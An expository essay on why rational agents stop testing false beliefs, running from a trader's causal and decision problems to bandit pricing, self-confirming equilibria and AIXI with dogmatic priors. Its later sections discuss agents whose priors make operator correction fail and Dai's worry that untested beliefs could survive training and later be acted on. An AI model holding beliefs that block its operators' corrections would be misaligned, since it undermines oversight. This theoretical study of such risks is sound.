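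One experiment may not be enough to identify the cause, either. A hidden third factor, such as general prosperity, could cause both X and Y. If it is present in half of all seasons, and X and Y each match it about 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other, the frequencies would be exactly those in the table. Filling the warehouse would then leave the probability of ships at 0.5, just as it would if Y caused X. To tell these two explanations apart, she would have to change Y, perhaps by paying ships to call, and see whether the warehouse filled.

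*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) ranks imagining what would have happened above seeing and doing. Suppose the trader has established that a full warehouse causes ships to come, and she wants to know whether they would have come in a season when the warehouse was not full and no ships came. Perhaps ships come when the warehouse is full and stay away when it is not, except in the 10 per cent of seasons when some accident reverses the pattern. No accident happened that season, so ships would certainly have come had the warehouse been full. Or perhaps separate accidents govern what happens with a full warehouse and without one, in which case the probability is only 90 per cent. Both versions predict the same results for every experiment she could run on the warehouse, because it cannot be both full and not full in the same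 season. Even acting therefore cannot correct a false belief about which version is true.

### When passive data do identify a cause

The observer cannot tell whether full warehouses attract ships or ships fill the warehouse, partly because only those two variables are recorded. Recording a third can help. Suppose the trader also records the wind, and finds that ships are correlated with both good winds and full warehouses, but that winds and warehouses are unrelated. If ships filled the warehouse, good winds would help fill it by bringing ships, so winds and warehouses would be correlated. They are not, so full warehouses must attract ships.

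That inference needs three assumptions. The first is that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects carry further information about it (the causal Markov condition). The second is that no two influences cancel exactly (faithfulness). They would cancel if good winds brought visiting ships that filled the warehouse, but also let local merchants sail and empty it by the same amount. The third is that no unrecorded factor affects both warehouses and ships, because such a factor would produce the same pattern without either causing the other.

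There are other ways to learn causes by watching, but each works only under certain conditions. If the trader already knows that ships can't influence the warehouse, and has recorded every common cause of the two, she can compare seasons that were alike in those respects and estimate the warehouse's effect on ships. If lightning occasionally burns the warehouse down, regardless of trade, she can treat the fires as an experiment, but she must be sure that the storms don't also keep ships away. When quantities vary continuously, she can sometimes infer the direction of causation from the shape of the random scatter, but she can't do this with a symmetrical table of zeros and ones. Timing may not settle the direction either, because a warehouse that fills in April before ships arrive in May may have attracted them, or merchants may have filled it because they knew that ships were coming.

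Pearl holds that every causal conclusion from passive data rests on some causal assumption. The trader can therefore skip the experiment only if she already believes something about causes that her table does not show, and an error in that belief carries over into her conclusion.

### Evidence, action or neither

The trader can correct a badly added column by rechecking the arithmetic, without new evidence or any action in the world. To correct her belief about how often harvests are bad, she needs evidence, but it will reach her whatever she does. She also needs evidence to learn whether T is true, and somebody has to bring it from the market or tell her how T is linked to something she can see at home. She has to get it herself only if every rival hypothesis makes the same predictions about everything that would otherwise reach her, including what other people would tell her. To learn whether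 the warehouses influence the ships or the ships influence the warehouses, she needs an intervention, either by her or by lightning, unless she is willing to rely on assumptions.

The trader can learn less about herself than about the market from other people's voyages. A hundred honest captains could convince her that the market pays well and still leave her unsure whether she would keep her nerve in a storm, or bargain as hard in Africa as she does at home. Their accounts of how most people fare are some evidence of how she would fare, but she may not learn how she differs from most people until she sails.

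## When a rational agent decides that testing is not worth it

The trader can find out whether T is true by sailing to the market. But she would be away from her business for a season, and she thinks the voyage will probably fail. Whether she should go depends on how much the answer is worth to her and how much she expects to lose by going.

### The value of information

For simplicity, suppose one journey shows whether T or M is true. The trader earns 1 a season at home, and on a journey she earns 2 if T is true and 0 if M is true. With a credence of 5 per cent in T, she expects only 0.1 from a journey, so she stays at home.

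Now an honest captain offers to tell her for free which hypothesis is true. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he will name T, in which case she will travel and earn 2 instead of 1. Otherwise she will stay at home, as she would have anyway. His offer raises her expected income for the season from 1 to 1.05. The extra 0.05 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after a test instead of before it.

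I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that this value is never negative if the evidence is free. Write P(e) for the probability of a result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a given that result. An agent that acts at once has to pick a single action for all results, so the most it can expect is

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ]

An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result, and expects

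Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ]

The second figure is at least as large as the first, because an agent that has run the test can still do whatever it would have done without testing. It is larger only if some possible result would lead the agent to a better choice.

Others reached this result before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces forerunners of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) also credits L. J. Savage and extends the proof to agents who are not certain of what they have observed.

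Even free evidence can be worth nothing if it cannot change the agent's decision. Suppose the captain tells the truth only 80 per cent of the time. If he reports a good market, the trader's credence in T rises from 5 to 17 per cent, but she would need 50 per cent to prefer a journey this season, so she stays at home whatever he says. A second captain who independently agrees raises her credence to 46 per cent, which is still too low. A third raises it to 77 per cent, and she sails. A trader who valued each report separately would therefore pay nothing for any of them, although the three together are worth about 0.018.

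Good's proof also assumes that looking changes nothing else. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. For instance, the trader may do better not to ask questions if they would alert a rival who would then reach the market first.

### What a journey costs

Without a captain, the trader has to find out for herself. If T is true, she will earn 2 this season and in every later one. If M is true, she will earn nothing this season and then go home for good. An income of 1 a season for ever is worth 1/(1−γ) today. Writing p for her credence in T, her two options are worth:

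stay at home: 1/(1−γ)

travel: p × 2/(1−γ) + (1−p) × γ/(1−γ)

Multiplying both by 1−γ shows that she should travel if 2p + (1−p)γ is more than 1, which means

p > (1−γ)/(2−γ)

| Discount factor γ | Credence in T needed to travel | Value of staying at home | Value of travelling, at 5% in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 10 | 9.55 |
| 0.95 | 4.8% | 20 | 20.05 |
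| 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 | 104.05 |

The trader who gives T a 5 per cent probability stays at home at γ = 0.9 and sails at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.9, the captain's free answer would be worth 0.5 to her, a 5 per cent chance of extra income worth 10. A journey gives her the same answer but costs her a season's income if M is true, an expected cost of 0.95, which is more than the answer is worth. At γ = 0.95 she cares more about the later seasons in which she would use the answer, so it is worth 1, which exceeds the same expected cost.

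The less patient trader never goes. After a season at home her credence is still 5 per cent, so she repeats the same calculation and stays home again. Planning the journey for a later year wouldn't help, since that only postpones an expected loss. If T is true, she settles for a lifetime income worth 10 when she could have had 20.

She would test if she were patient enough, as would anyone with a credence in T above zero. At a credence of 5 per cent, she needs a γ above 0.947, and at 1 per cent, above about 0.99.

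### When a failed journey cannot be undone

Patience helps because the trader loses only one season's earnings if the journey fails. Suppose that under M the ship sinks, or pirates take everything she owns, and she never earns anything again. The journey may then lead to a trap, a situation she cannot leave. Travelling is now worth p × 2/(1−γ), and staying at home is still worth 1/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) cancels, so she travels only if p is above 50 per cent, whatever her discount factor.

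With γ = 0.95 and a 5 per cent credence in T, a journey is worth 2 and staying home is worth 20. A more patient trader cares proportionally more about both the good years that T would bring and the years she would lose under M.

Some failures fall between these cases and cost the trader several seasons' income. If a failed journey costs k seasons' income, the threshold becomes (1−γᵏ)/(2−γᵏ). At γ = 0.95, the threshold is 4.8 per cent for one lost season and about 29 per cent for ten. For any fixed k, a patient enough trader would still make the journey.

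The danger can deter the trader from testing even if it isn't real. If T is true, there were never any pirates, but she weighs the danger by her credence in it, and she learns nothing about pirates in Africa by spending a season at home. Even an agent as capable as AIXI can be given a prior that makes it avoid testing for the same reason.

### Giving up after bad luck

An agent may also test its belief a few times and stop before discovering that it is false. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who can charge one of two prices and does not know how likely a customer is to buy at either. The seller discounts future profits and follows the optimal policy, which takes into account what he might learn from each customer. Rothschild showed that the seller may still never learn which price is better, because there is some chance that he tries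 the better price, has a run of customers who don't buy, and charges the worse price from then on.

The trader's voyages show where that probability comes from. As before, a voyage makes a profit with probability 0.9 under T and 0.1 under M. A profitable voyage pays 2 and a losing one pays 0. The trader's credence in T starts at 50 per cent. At γ = 0.9, her best policy is to keep sailing until it falls below about 12 per cent. A single loss takes it from 50 to 10 per cent, so she gives up as soon as her losses outnumber her profits by one.

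Suppose T is true, and let x be the chance that this ever happens. Either her first voyage loses money, or it makes a profit and she later falls behind by two, one step at a time:

x = 0.1 + 0.9x²

The solution is x = 1/9, so she has an 11 per cent chance of abandoning a good market for life. At γ = 0.95 she keeps sailing until her probability that the market is good falls below about 6 per cent, which happens only when losses outnumber profits by two. In a good market, the chance of that is 1/81, or 1.2 per cent. More patience makes permanent error less likely, but it remains possible for any γ below 1.

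Two sellers with the same prior and the same kind of customers can therefore settle permanently on different prices because of early luck. Their customers may also mislead them on purpose. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* considers a large regular customer who may turn down an offer now so that his supplier will think he is sensitive to price and make him a better offer later.

### A price that reveals nothing

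Rothschild's seller has only two prices to choose from, so every test costs him the full difference in expected profit between them. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, studied a seller who can charge any price in a range, and so can experiment with small changes. This seller knows that demand follows one of two straight lines, but not which. McLennan showed that this seller, too, may never find out.

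*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a numerical example. At price p, the chance that a customer buys is 1.4 − 0.9p on the steep line and 0.8 − 0.3p on the shallow one. The best price is 0.78 if the steep line is right and 1.33 if the shallow one is. The lines cross at a price of 1, where the chance of a sale is 0.5, so a sale and a refusal at that price both have a likelihood ratio of 1.

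Suppose the seller gives the shallow line a credence of two thirds. His expected demand is then 1 − 0.5p, and the price that maximizes expected revenue from the next customer is 1. He charges 1, learns nothing, and so charges 1 again. He earns 0.5 per customer, which is about 6 per cent less than he could earn if the shallow line is right and about 8 per cent less if the steep one is.

A seller whose credence in the shallow line starts at one half can also end up at two thirds if he always charges whatever earns most from the next customer. As his credence rises towards two thirds, his price approaches 1 and he learns less from each sale. Harrison and colleagues prove that his credence can never cross two thirds, so it must converge either to two thirds or to zero.

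The chance of each limit follows from the rule that an agent's expected posterior equals its prior. For the two limits to average one half, he must have a 3/4 chance of ending at two thirds. If the shallow line is true, he cannot become certain that it is false, so he always ends at two thirds and never learns the truth. If the steep line is true, he fails to learn it with probability 1/2. In general, if his credence in the shallow line starts at q, below the sticking point c, the chance of never learning that the steep line is true is q(1−c) / [c(1−q)].

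In 10,000 simulated runs of this example, Harrison and colleagues found that after 500 customers the seller had lost, on average, about as much as he could have earned from 27 customers at the best price. The loss kept growing in proportion to the number of customers. With a pair of S-shaped demand curves, the same short-sighted seller learned quickly, though he wasn't trying to. As his credence passed 54 per cent, the price he thought best jumped from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping 0.95, the only price at which he would have learned nothing.

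A seller who cares about future income has a reason to move away from a price of 1, and a small move costs him little. At a price of 1.1, his expected income from the next customer falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. But he also learns little, since his credence in the shallow line will move from 67 per cent to about 70 or 64 per cent. Halving the price change cuts both the cost and the expected benefit of the experiment to roughly a quarter, so a smaller experiment offers no better return. McLennan proved that, for some demand lines, a seller who values future profits and follows the optimal policy may still never learn which line is true.

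The proof covers small discount factors. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, explain that when γ is close to 1, an almost uninformative action is generally not worth choosing, so in McLennan's example the optimal price jumps over the crossing point. They also extend the result to any finite number of hypotheses. Near the sticking point, learning slows when the agent's beliefs move towards it, because the next price is less informative, and speeds up when they move away. The steps towards the point can therefore outweigh the steps away from it, and the agent's beliefs may converge there.

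### Where learning can stop

*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) analyses the general problem that these traders and sellers face. In each period an agent chooses an action and sees an outcome, which depends on the action and on a fixed fact the agent does not know. The agent discounts the future and plans over an infinite horizon. Easley and Kiefer found that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but that the optimal policy leads them to the truth in some cases and not in others.

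Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, describe two conditions that must hold once such an agent's beliefs and action stop changing. The action must maximize expected reward for a single period, given the agent's beliefs. Those beliefs must assign probability 1 to hypotheses that the agent's observations under that action cannot distinguish from the truth.

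Once even a patient agent's beliefs have stopped changing, it has nothing more to learn from its action, so it chooses the one with the best immediate reward. An agent could therefore get stuck in a state of uncertainty where the action with the best immediate reward doesn't distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. The trader at home is in such a state whenever her credence in T is between zero and 50 per cent, but she doesn't necessarily get stuck. At 30 per cent and γ = 0.9, she would sail, because her credence is well above her threshold of 9.1 per cent.

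*The ignorant monopolist redux* recalls a monopolist, described by Clower in 1959, who finds the most profitable price by small steps and never learns what demand is like at prices far from it. His ignorance costs him nothing, because he has no use for that knowledge. The trader, by contrast, loses half of what she could have earned because she knows nothing about the better action.

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) reviews this literature before turning to agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth. It reports that when the prior does include the truth, an agent who is patient enough, or who gives up little enough by testing, will very probably learn enough to act as well as if it had known the truth all along. This result doesn't cover the trader who fears pirates, because she would give up too much by testing however patient she was.

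### False beliefs about moves nobody makes

So far the trader has faced a world that does not respond to her. Other people do respond, and it is especially hard to learn what they would do in situations that never arise. Suppose the African market has a ruler who could either trade fairly with a visiting merchant or seize her cargo. The trader is nearly sure that he would seize it, so she stays at home. In fact he would trade fairly, because he wants her to come back, but he never gets the chance to show it.

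Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named such situations "self-confirming equilibria" in 1993. In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player does what is best given his or her beliefs, and nothing that any player observes contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be false about moves that nobody makes. The more familiar Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires each player's action to be best against what the others would really do, including in situations that never come about.

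Untested false beliefs can also change what people do. Suppose two partners share a business and earn 1 each. Either could take the other to court, where a judge would give one of them the whole business, worth 3, and leave the other with nothing. Each is sure that the judge would favour the other partner, so neither goes to court and neither learns whom the judge would favour.

The partners cannot both be right about the judge. Suppose the judge would favour the first partner with probability x, whoever brought the case. The first partner is content to keep the peace only if 3x is at most 1, which requires x to be at most 1/3. The second is content only if 3(1−x) is at most 1, which requires x to be at least 2/3. No x meets both conditions, so if the partners had correct beliefs about the judge, at least one of them would sue. The peace is a self-confirming equilibrium, but no Nash equilibrium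 produces it.

Battigalli and colleagues connect this to the single learner by treating her surroundings as the other player. The trader at home is in a self-confirming equilibrium with nature, since her action is best given her beliefs and her ledger is consistent with them. Patience helps here too. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, patient, rational players with open-minded priors that include the truth can settle only on outcomes that some Nash equilibrium would produce. One of the partners would eventually think it worth going to court to see what the judge does.

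### Preferring the risks one knows

An agent may also dislike not knowing the odds. Battigalli and colleagues use a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are green or yellow in unknown proportions. A player bets on a colour, wins 1 euro if it comes up, and learns only whether she has won. If she has no reason to expect either green or yellow to be more common, she gives yellow a one-third chance, the same as black. If she still prefers to bet on black because its odds are known, she is ambiguity averse.

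If she always bets on black, she wins a third of the time and never finds out how many balls are yellow. If all the other balls are yellow, she could have won twice as often by betting on yellow.

To model this preference, Battigalli and colleagues use a formula that works out the expected utility of an action under each hypothesis, and then averages the results through a function φ that flattens out as it rises:

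V(a) = φ⁻¹( Σ P(h) × φ( EU(a | h) ) )

This is ordinary expected utility when φ is a straight line, but when φ is a square root, unknown odds lower an action's value. If the player thinks it equally likely that two thirds of the balls are yellow or that none are, a bet on yellow is worth only 1/6 to her, although its average chance of winning is 1/3.

The same formula can keep the trader at home. Suppose she applies it, with a square root, to her total discounted income under T and under M. At γ = 0.95, the probability of T above which she travels then rises from 4.8 to 5.8 per cent. If she gives T a probability of 5 per cent, she now stays at home for ever, though she would have travelled before. As ambiguity aversion grows without limit, the formula becomes a rule of judging each action by its worst case. Under that rule, she would not travel at any γ below 1 unless she had ruled out M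 completely.

Experience can strengthen this preference. Someone who starts out equally unsure about two actions and tries one of them comes to know its odds but remains just as unsure about the other. The action she has tried gains an advantage unrelated to how good it is. Battigalli and colleagues call such actions "certainty traps". They prove that behaviour and beliefs converge with probability 1, and they show by example that stronger ambiguity aversion tends to discourage experiments and make the agent less likely to end up choosing the best action. Good's proof doesn't apply to an ambiguity-averse agent, because it assumes ordinary expected utility.

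### Whether the agent has made a mistake

The trader at γ = 0.9 has good reason not to test. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly and found that the value of what she might learn is less than the cost of the test. Good's theorem does not count against her, because her test is not free. T is true, but she does not know that, so its truth does not make her decision wrong.

The results of traders like her would also support her decision. Suppose many such traders each face a different distant market, and one market in twenty is good. If they all stay at home, one in twenty of them is wrong about her market, which is the risk each accepted. If they all sailed once to find out, they would be worse off by 0.45 each on average.

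This justifies the decision but not the belief behind it. Suppose one market in ten is in fact good. A journey would then be worth 10.1 on average, compared with 10 for staying at home, so the traders would do slightly better to sail. None of them would find this out, because they would have to sail to learn the true share of good markets, and they stay at home.

A decision that is right for one trader can also be wrong for a group. If several traders at γ = 0.9 face the same market and share what they learn, the one who sails loses 0.45 in expectation, but each of the others gains 0.45 from a 5 per cent chance of doubling her income from next season onwards. A group of three therefore gains overall if one trader sails, but each will prefer to wait for someone else to go unless the other two pay her. Loertscher and McLennan note the same problem in models of many learners, where nobody compensates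 experimenters for the benefit others receive.

Her defence depends most heavily on her prior. At γ = 0.95 the threshold is just under 4.8 per cent. A trader who starts at 5 per cent sails once and learns whether T is true, while one who starts at 4.5 per cent never sails. If T is true, the first trader's lifetime income is worth 40 and the second's is worth 20. Both priors are coherent, and neither trader has evidence that hers is better.

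## How a prior can stop even an ideal learner from exploring

A small difference between two coherent priors can decide whether the trader ever sails. One way to settle such cases would be to find a prior that every learner ought to start from. Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious candidate in 1964, suggesting that a learner should consider every pattern a computer could produce and give more credence to the simpler ones. Marcus Hutter later built AIXI on this idea. AIXI can still get stuck with a false belief, even though it has unlimited computing power and gives every computable environment some credence, and some versions of it never explore at all.

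### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a string of zeros and ones, which can encode any data. It uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, where each program is also a string of zeros and ones. The predictor keeps every program that would print the data so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a 1 is the total weight of the kept programs that print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of those that print anything next.

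*Embedded Agency* describes the same prior as the output of a universal machine whose input is coin flips. Ten flips produce a given ten-bit program with probability 1/1,024, which is the program's weight in the prior.

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros, and only two programs fit them: a 10-bit program that prints zeros for ever and a 16-bit program that switches to ones after the tenth zero. The first has 64 times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives another zero a probability of 98.5 per cent. Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this result depends on the machine. A "natural" machine has a shorter program for endless zeros, while a "gruesome" one has a shorter program for the switch. If the two lengths were swapped, the predictor would give another zero a probability of only 1.5 per cent after the same data.

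A bad choice of universal machine does limited damage to a predictor. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a compiler, a program that translates between them. If the compiler is 50 bits long, a program written for one machine needs at most 50 extra bits to run on the other. The program's weight may then fall by a factor of 2⁵⁰, but the predictor can recover.

Suppose the shortest program for the true sequence has K bits. The total weight of the programs that fit the data starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−K), because the true program always fits. Each time the predictor guesses the wrong symbol, the data refute programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total can halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes, even in an endless sequence. Changing the machine raises this limit by at most the length of the compiler, here 50 mistakes.

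### How AIXI chooses an action

In AIXI, the programs stand for environments. Each one reads the agent's actions and prints an observation and a reward in response to each. AIXI then repeats these steps:

1. It keeps every program that would have printed the observations and rewards it has received, given the actions it took, and weights each by 2^(−length).
2. For each policy, it works out the expected discounted reward under each remaining program, and averages the results by weight.
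3. It takes the next action of the policy with the highest average, receives a new observation and reward, and returns to the first step.

In symbols, AIXI gives a series of observations and rewards e, in response to actions a, the probability

ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that print e when they read a

and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. A program can also read further coin flips from its input and use them to simulate an environment that involves chance. No real computer could run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute what it would do. Its programs also describe only what lies outside the agent, so AIXI has no model of itself.

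The predictor's guarantee does not carry over to AIXI. The predictor overcomes its bias because a false program that makes it guess wrongly loses weight as soon as the next symbol arrives. AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a program that is wrong only about other actions loses no weight. Two predictors with different machines also read the same string, whereas two AIXIs with different machines may choose different first actions and never see the same data again. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can have no such guarantee by constructing a prior that can hold the agent to almost any behaviour.

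### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior ξ and any policy π that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. It adds an environment ν that gives the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates from π, ν pays a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.01, the odds of ν to ξ are 100:1, so the agent is about 99 per cent sure that deviating leads to hell. (The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.) The new prior still counts as universal because it gives every computable environment some weight.

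Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a discounted average of its rewards. The theorem applies to any computable policy π, any universal prior ξ and any ε above zero. For each such choice, there is a universal prior ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and ξ gives π an expected value above ε.

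The proof compares the value of following π with the value of deviating from it. Following π is worth the same under ν and ξ, so its value is above ε. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is below ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent expects a policy that earns an average of 0.02 to beat every alternative, even if some alternative would really earn 1. More patience would not lead the agent to explore, just as it would not for the trader who feared pirates.

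The agent never observes anything that counts against its belief in hell, because ν and ξ give the same predictions as long as it follows π. Their odds therefore stay at 100:1 until the agent deviates from π, which it never does. It still learns a great deal, since programs within ξ that don't fit the data are ruled out, and the forecasts of ν improve equally because they are copies of those of ξ.

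Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory, illustrated the result with an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its prior gives weight ε to an ordinary universal prior. The remaining weight goes to an environment that behaves the same way as long as the agent prints that sentence, but gives no further reward once it prints anything else. The agent therefore never prints anything else, so it never learns that it could do so without losing all future reward.

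Dai's agent would stop printing the sentence only if its expected reward for doing so fell below ε, when it would have little to lose by trying something new. Its operators could eventually cause this by giving it zero reward every time, but when ε is tiny, they may never manage it. Suppose ε is one in a million, and the agent uses Laplace's rule to estimate its chance of a reward as (k+1)/(n+2) after k rewards in n attempts. The operators would have to withhold the reward about a million times in a row. If the agent received a single stray reward, which Dai suggests a cosmic ray might cause, they would have to withhold it about two million times.

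A small bias in the prior can produce such an agent. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the ordinary machine need about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which is 20 bits when ε is one in a million. Those 20 bits raise the maximum number of mistakes a predictor can make over an endless sequence by about 20, but they can prevent an agent from ever exploring.

The difference remains even when the agent's task is to predict. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each symbol it guesses correctly and 0 for each mistake. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third symbol right, although random guessing would get half right. Because its on-policy forecasts become accurate, the agent may even foresee its mistakes, but it still makes them because it believes the other answer would end all reward.

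These results also undermine earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the measure. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it has a dogmatic prior, and that doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable prior.

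AIXI was also known to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever another policy departs from it, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever for following the original policy at that point and 0 for departing from it.

### Stopping when things are good enough

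AIXI can fail to learn to act optimally even when its universal prior is less extreme than a dogmatic one. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available to it shrinks to zero over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, recount that Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets a weaker version of this standard, in which only the average gap has to shrink to zero. Orseau (2010) refuted the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. His proof covers every universal prior that an agent fixes at the start and then updates by Bayes' rule, so choosing a better machine to define the prior does not avoid the problem.

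Leike gives a compact version of the proof, which goes roughly as follows. The agent has two levers. The first gives a reward of ½ every time. The second starts a run of periods without reward, which lasts longer the later the agent pulls it. At γ = 0.9, the run lasts about 44 periods if the agent pulls the lever at time 100 and about 66 at time 1,000. In general, a pull at time t leaves the agent with a value of at most 1/t.

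The agent eventually stops pulling the second lever for good. Suppose instead that it kept returning to that lever forever. Each time it did so, its policy would be worth almost nothing, and by the guarantee for on-policy beliefs, the agent would come to estimate that value correctly. But the true environment is deterministic, so the agent's credence in it never falls below its prior weight w, and the agent must value staying with the first lever at w/2 or more. An agent that maximises expected reward cannot keep choosing something it values at almost nothing over something it values at w/2.

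Another environment is identical up to that point, but its second lever pays 1 from then on. There the agent earns ½ forever when it could have earned twice as much. It can't notice this because the first lever pays exactly what it did before. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", a term Leike quotes.

The agent gives some credence to such a change, but not enough to keep checking. Suppose the trader gives a credence of ½ to her distant market never improving, and 1/(2k(k+1)) to its becoming good in season k and staying good. In season 10 she sails and finds that the market is still bad, which leaves her with a credence of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, that it will ever improve. At γ = 0.9, a voyage is worth making only if that credence is above 9.1 per cent, so she never sails again, even if the market improves the following season. The market could improve in any of infinitely many seasons,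 but her credences in them cannot add up to more than 1, so the credence left for later seasons must shrink towards zero while the cost of a voyage stays the same.

Orseau's agent stops exploring, even without fearing hell, because it expects to lose more from another test than it would gain, much as Rothschild's seller did. Orseau's result holds for all universal priors, but only in some environments. The dogmatic prior is one specific prior that can stop an agent from exploring in any environment where the expected value of the prescribed policy stays above ε.

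### Whether such priors are artificial

Some readers of Leike and Hutter's theorem objected that hell has a high probability only because the proof gives it one. They argued that an ordinary programming language with nothing strange added would probably not have this effect, though they offered this as an intuition, not a proof. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural.

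Others reply that nothing in the definition of AIXI excludes these machines. A universal prior only has to give every computable environment some weight, and a dogmatic prior does. Excluding it requires a further rule about which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal machines simulate each other. He hoped the resulting probabilities would settle into a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

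Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short compilers to and from some reference machine. This leaves open which machine should be the reference. It also may not exclude many dogmatic machines, because the length of their descriptions depends mainly on the policy they enforce, so a machine that enforces a simple policy such as "do nothing" can have a short description.

Solomonoff's prior is impossible to compute, so a real computer would have to use an approximation. Neth argues that the choice of approximation can matter forever, even for an agent that only makes predictions. He relies on Hilary Putnam's argument that, for any computable prior, one can build a computable sequence by always writing down whichever symbol is less likely under that prior. The prior never gives the next symbol a probability above ½, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.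 Two approximations may exclude different sequences in this way, and then the theorem on merging opinions no longer guarantees that they will agree. Someone who runs a Solomonoff predictor on an ordinary programming language therefore can't assume that the choice of language will stop mattering as data accumulate.

### An initial learning phase

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher then writing as Squark, saw no point in looking for the one correct prior. She suggested starting the agent with a phase of pure learning, in which its operators override its choices and make it try various outputs. Dai's agent would abandon its hell hypothesis as soon as one forced deviation brought a reward, because that hypothesis gives zero probability to any reward after a deviation. Kosoy expected all universal priors to lead to the same result after a long enough learning phase, although she granted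 that a ridiculous prior would require an extremely long one.

Dai asked how the operators would know that they had forced the agent to explore enough. Suppose its prior gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. The operators can't test this in training, so the belief would survive, and the agent might later act on it. Similarly, if a dogmatic prior predicts that deviations are harmless for the first ten years and lead to hell after that, ten years of forced exploration leave the odds of that prediction unchanged.

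Dai thought an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced, while one with a bad prior might remain dangerous however much it was trained. A learning phase would help if the prior was between these extremes and reliably became good after a certain amount of forced exploration, but he knew of no proposal for such a prior. Kosoy replied that even an agent with the right prior would need a learning phase, because it could not work out everything the prior implied at once and so would begin with a distorted version of it.

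Leike's thesis supports part of each position. It discusses a theorem of Hutter's, which implies that a Bayesian agent can learn enough to act optimally if the policy that produced its history explored enough. Such an agent could seek information until some time t and then switch to maximising reward, and the later it switched, the closer it would come to the best possible value. This favours Kosoy, since a learning phase of some length would be enough. But to check whether t is late enough, the agent would have to compare its policy with the best one for the true environment, and it doesn't know what that environment is, which is the difficulty Dai raised. Exploring enough may also mean trying actions that the agent can't undo, such as blowing up the sun.

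### What later work has settled

Leike's thesis also strengthens the theorem on dogmatic priors. The original proof uses a single hell environment that imitates the whole of ξ, so it requires ξ itself to be one of the environments the agent considers. In the thesis, each environment has its own copy that punishes deviations, which removes this requirement.

Later work also confirmed that the problem comes from how a Bayesian agent chooses its actions, and that other agents can avoid it. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that an agent which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior is asymptotically optimal on average over its random choices. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists two others that add a drive to gather information. But asymptotic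 optimality is a weak guarantee of safety. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters a trap it can't escape also counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

An agent that follows AIXI's rule does learn to act optimally in some narrower classes of environment. Leike describes one with finitely many states, where the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Even there, the result requires the agent's patience to grow without limit. With a fixed discount factor, a dogmatic prior can still prevent the agent from exploring, because a long enough punishment is almost as bad as an endless one. At γ = 0.9, losing the next hundred seasons' income costs the trader 99.997 per cent as much as losing all her future income.

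## When the truth is not among the hypotheses and tests are misread

The trader and AIXI gave the truth some credence but stopped testing. An agent can also keep testing its beliefs, apply Bayes' rule correctly to every result, and remain wrong because none of its hypotheses is true. Such an agent is misspecified, which is common. For example, anyone who assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises has ruled out every curved relationship between the two.

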